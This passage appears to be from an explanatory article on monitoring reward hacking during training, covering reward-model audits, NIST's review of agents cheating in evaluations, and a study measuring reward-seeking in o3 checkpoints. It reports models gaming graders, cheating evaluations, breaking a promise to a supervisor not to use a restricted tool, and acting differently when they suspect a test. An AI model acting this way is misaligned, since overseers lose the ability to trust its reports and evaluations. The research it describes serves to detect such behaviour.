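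This is a stronger argument against patches than against alarms, because a patch has to remove the flaw, while an alarm only has to prompt a closer look. Suppose a developer sees answers to how-to questions fill up with lists and audits the reward model in response. A broad enough audit of Skywork-V2-8B could have found the large bonus for false details, even though the bonus was unrelated to lists.

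NIST, the US standards agency, used a similar division of labor to look for AI agents cheating in evaluations. An automated tool reviewed the transcripts, and people then checked every case of successful cheating the agency reported. NIST improved the tool along the way but warned that it could still miss cases.

After an alarm, a developer with a limited budget for human ratings could start with the responses whose reward rose the most. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* found, with several rewards and model sizes, that hacks were more common among responses that earned a higher reward than the starting model's response to the same prompt. Suppose 300 of 1,000 responses are hacks, and 600 of the 1,000 gained reward. If 240 of those 600 are hacks, the share is 40% among the responses that gained reward, compared with 30% overall.

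False alarms are a problem even when a monitor is easy to run. If seven in ten alarms are false, staff may stop taking them seriously, particularly when the reward is rising and users seem happy.

### Reward-seeking that style does not reveal

Some failures might not change a policy's style. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training made a model "reward-seeking", meaning that it acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically, so no count of words or bullet points could distinguish them.

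Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other set reversed these preferences. If the first copy used list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap in the grader's favor would be 50 percentage points. A model with a fixed habit would show no gap, however often it used either style.

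They applied this method to checkpoints from OpenAI's training of o3 for capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor trended upward during training. Gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

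| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two columns together show that training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. When the model believed honesty was rewarded, broken promises fell from 24% to 9%, so a developer who saw only that column would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

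Ordinary testing would still have revealed a problem here, because the late checkpoint broke its promise nearly 87% of the time even before it saw any documents. The comparison between checkpoints is also imperfect, since both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty in general.

Two other results support the method. The gap on list comprehensions was 33 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular authority, the largest gaps on a set of short Python tasks favored that authority.

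Searching a model's reasoning would take less work but be less complete. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed graders explicitly in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took the action the grader favored in 39% to 42%. If the prompt makes claims about graders, as in the news-article test, the model may suspect it is being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training.

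*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's companion post, recommends auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training. Each audit requires fine-tuning at least two copies of the model and evaluating each one, which is far more work than counting words. A developer could run audits at a few scheduled checkpoints as well as after an alarm, since a reward-seeking model might never trigger an alarm.
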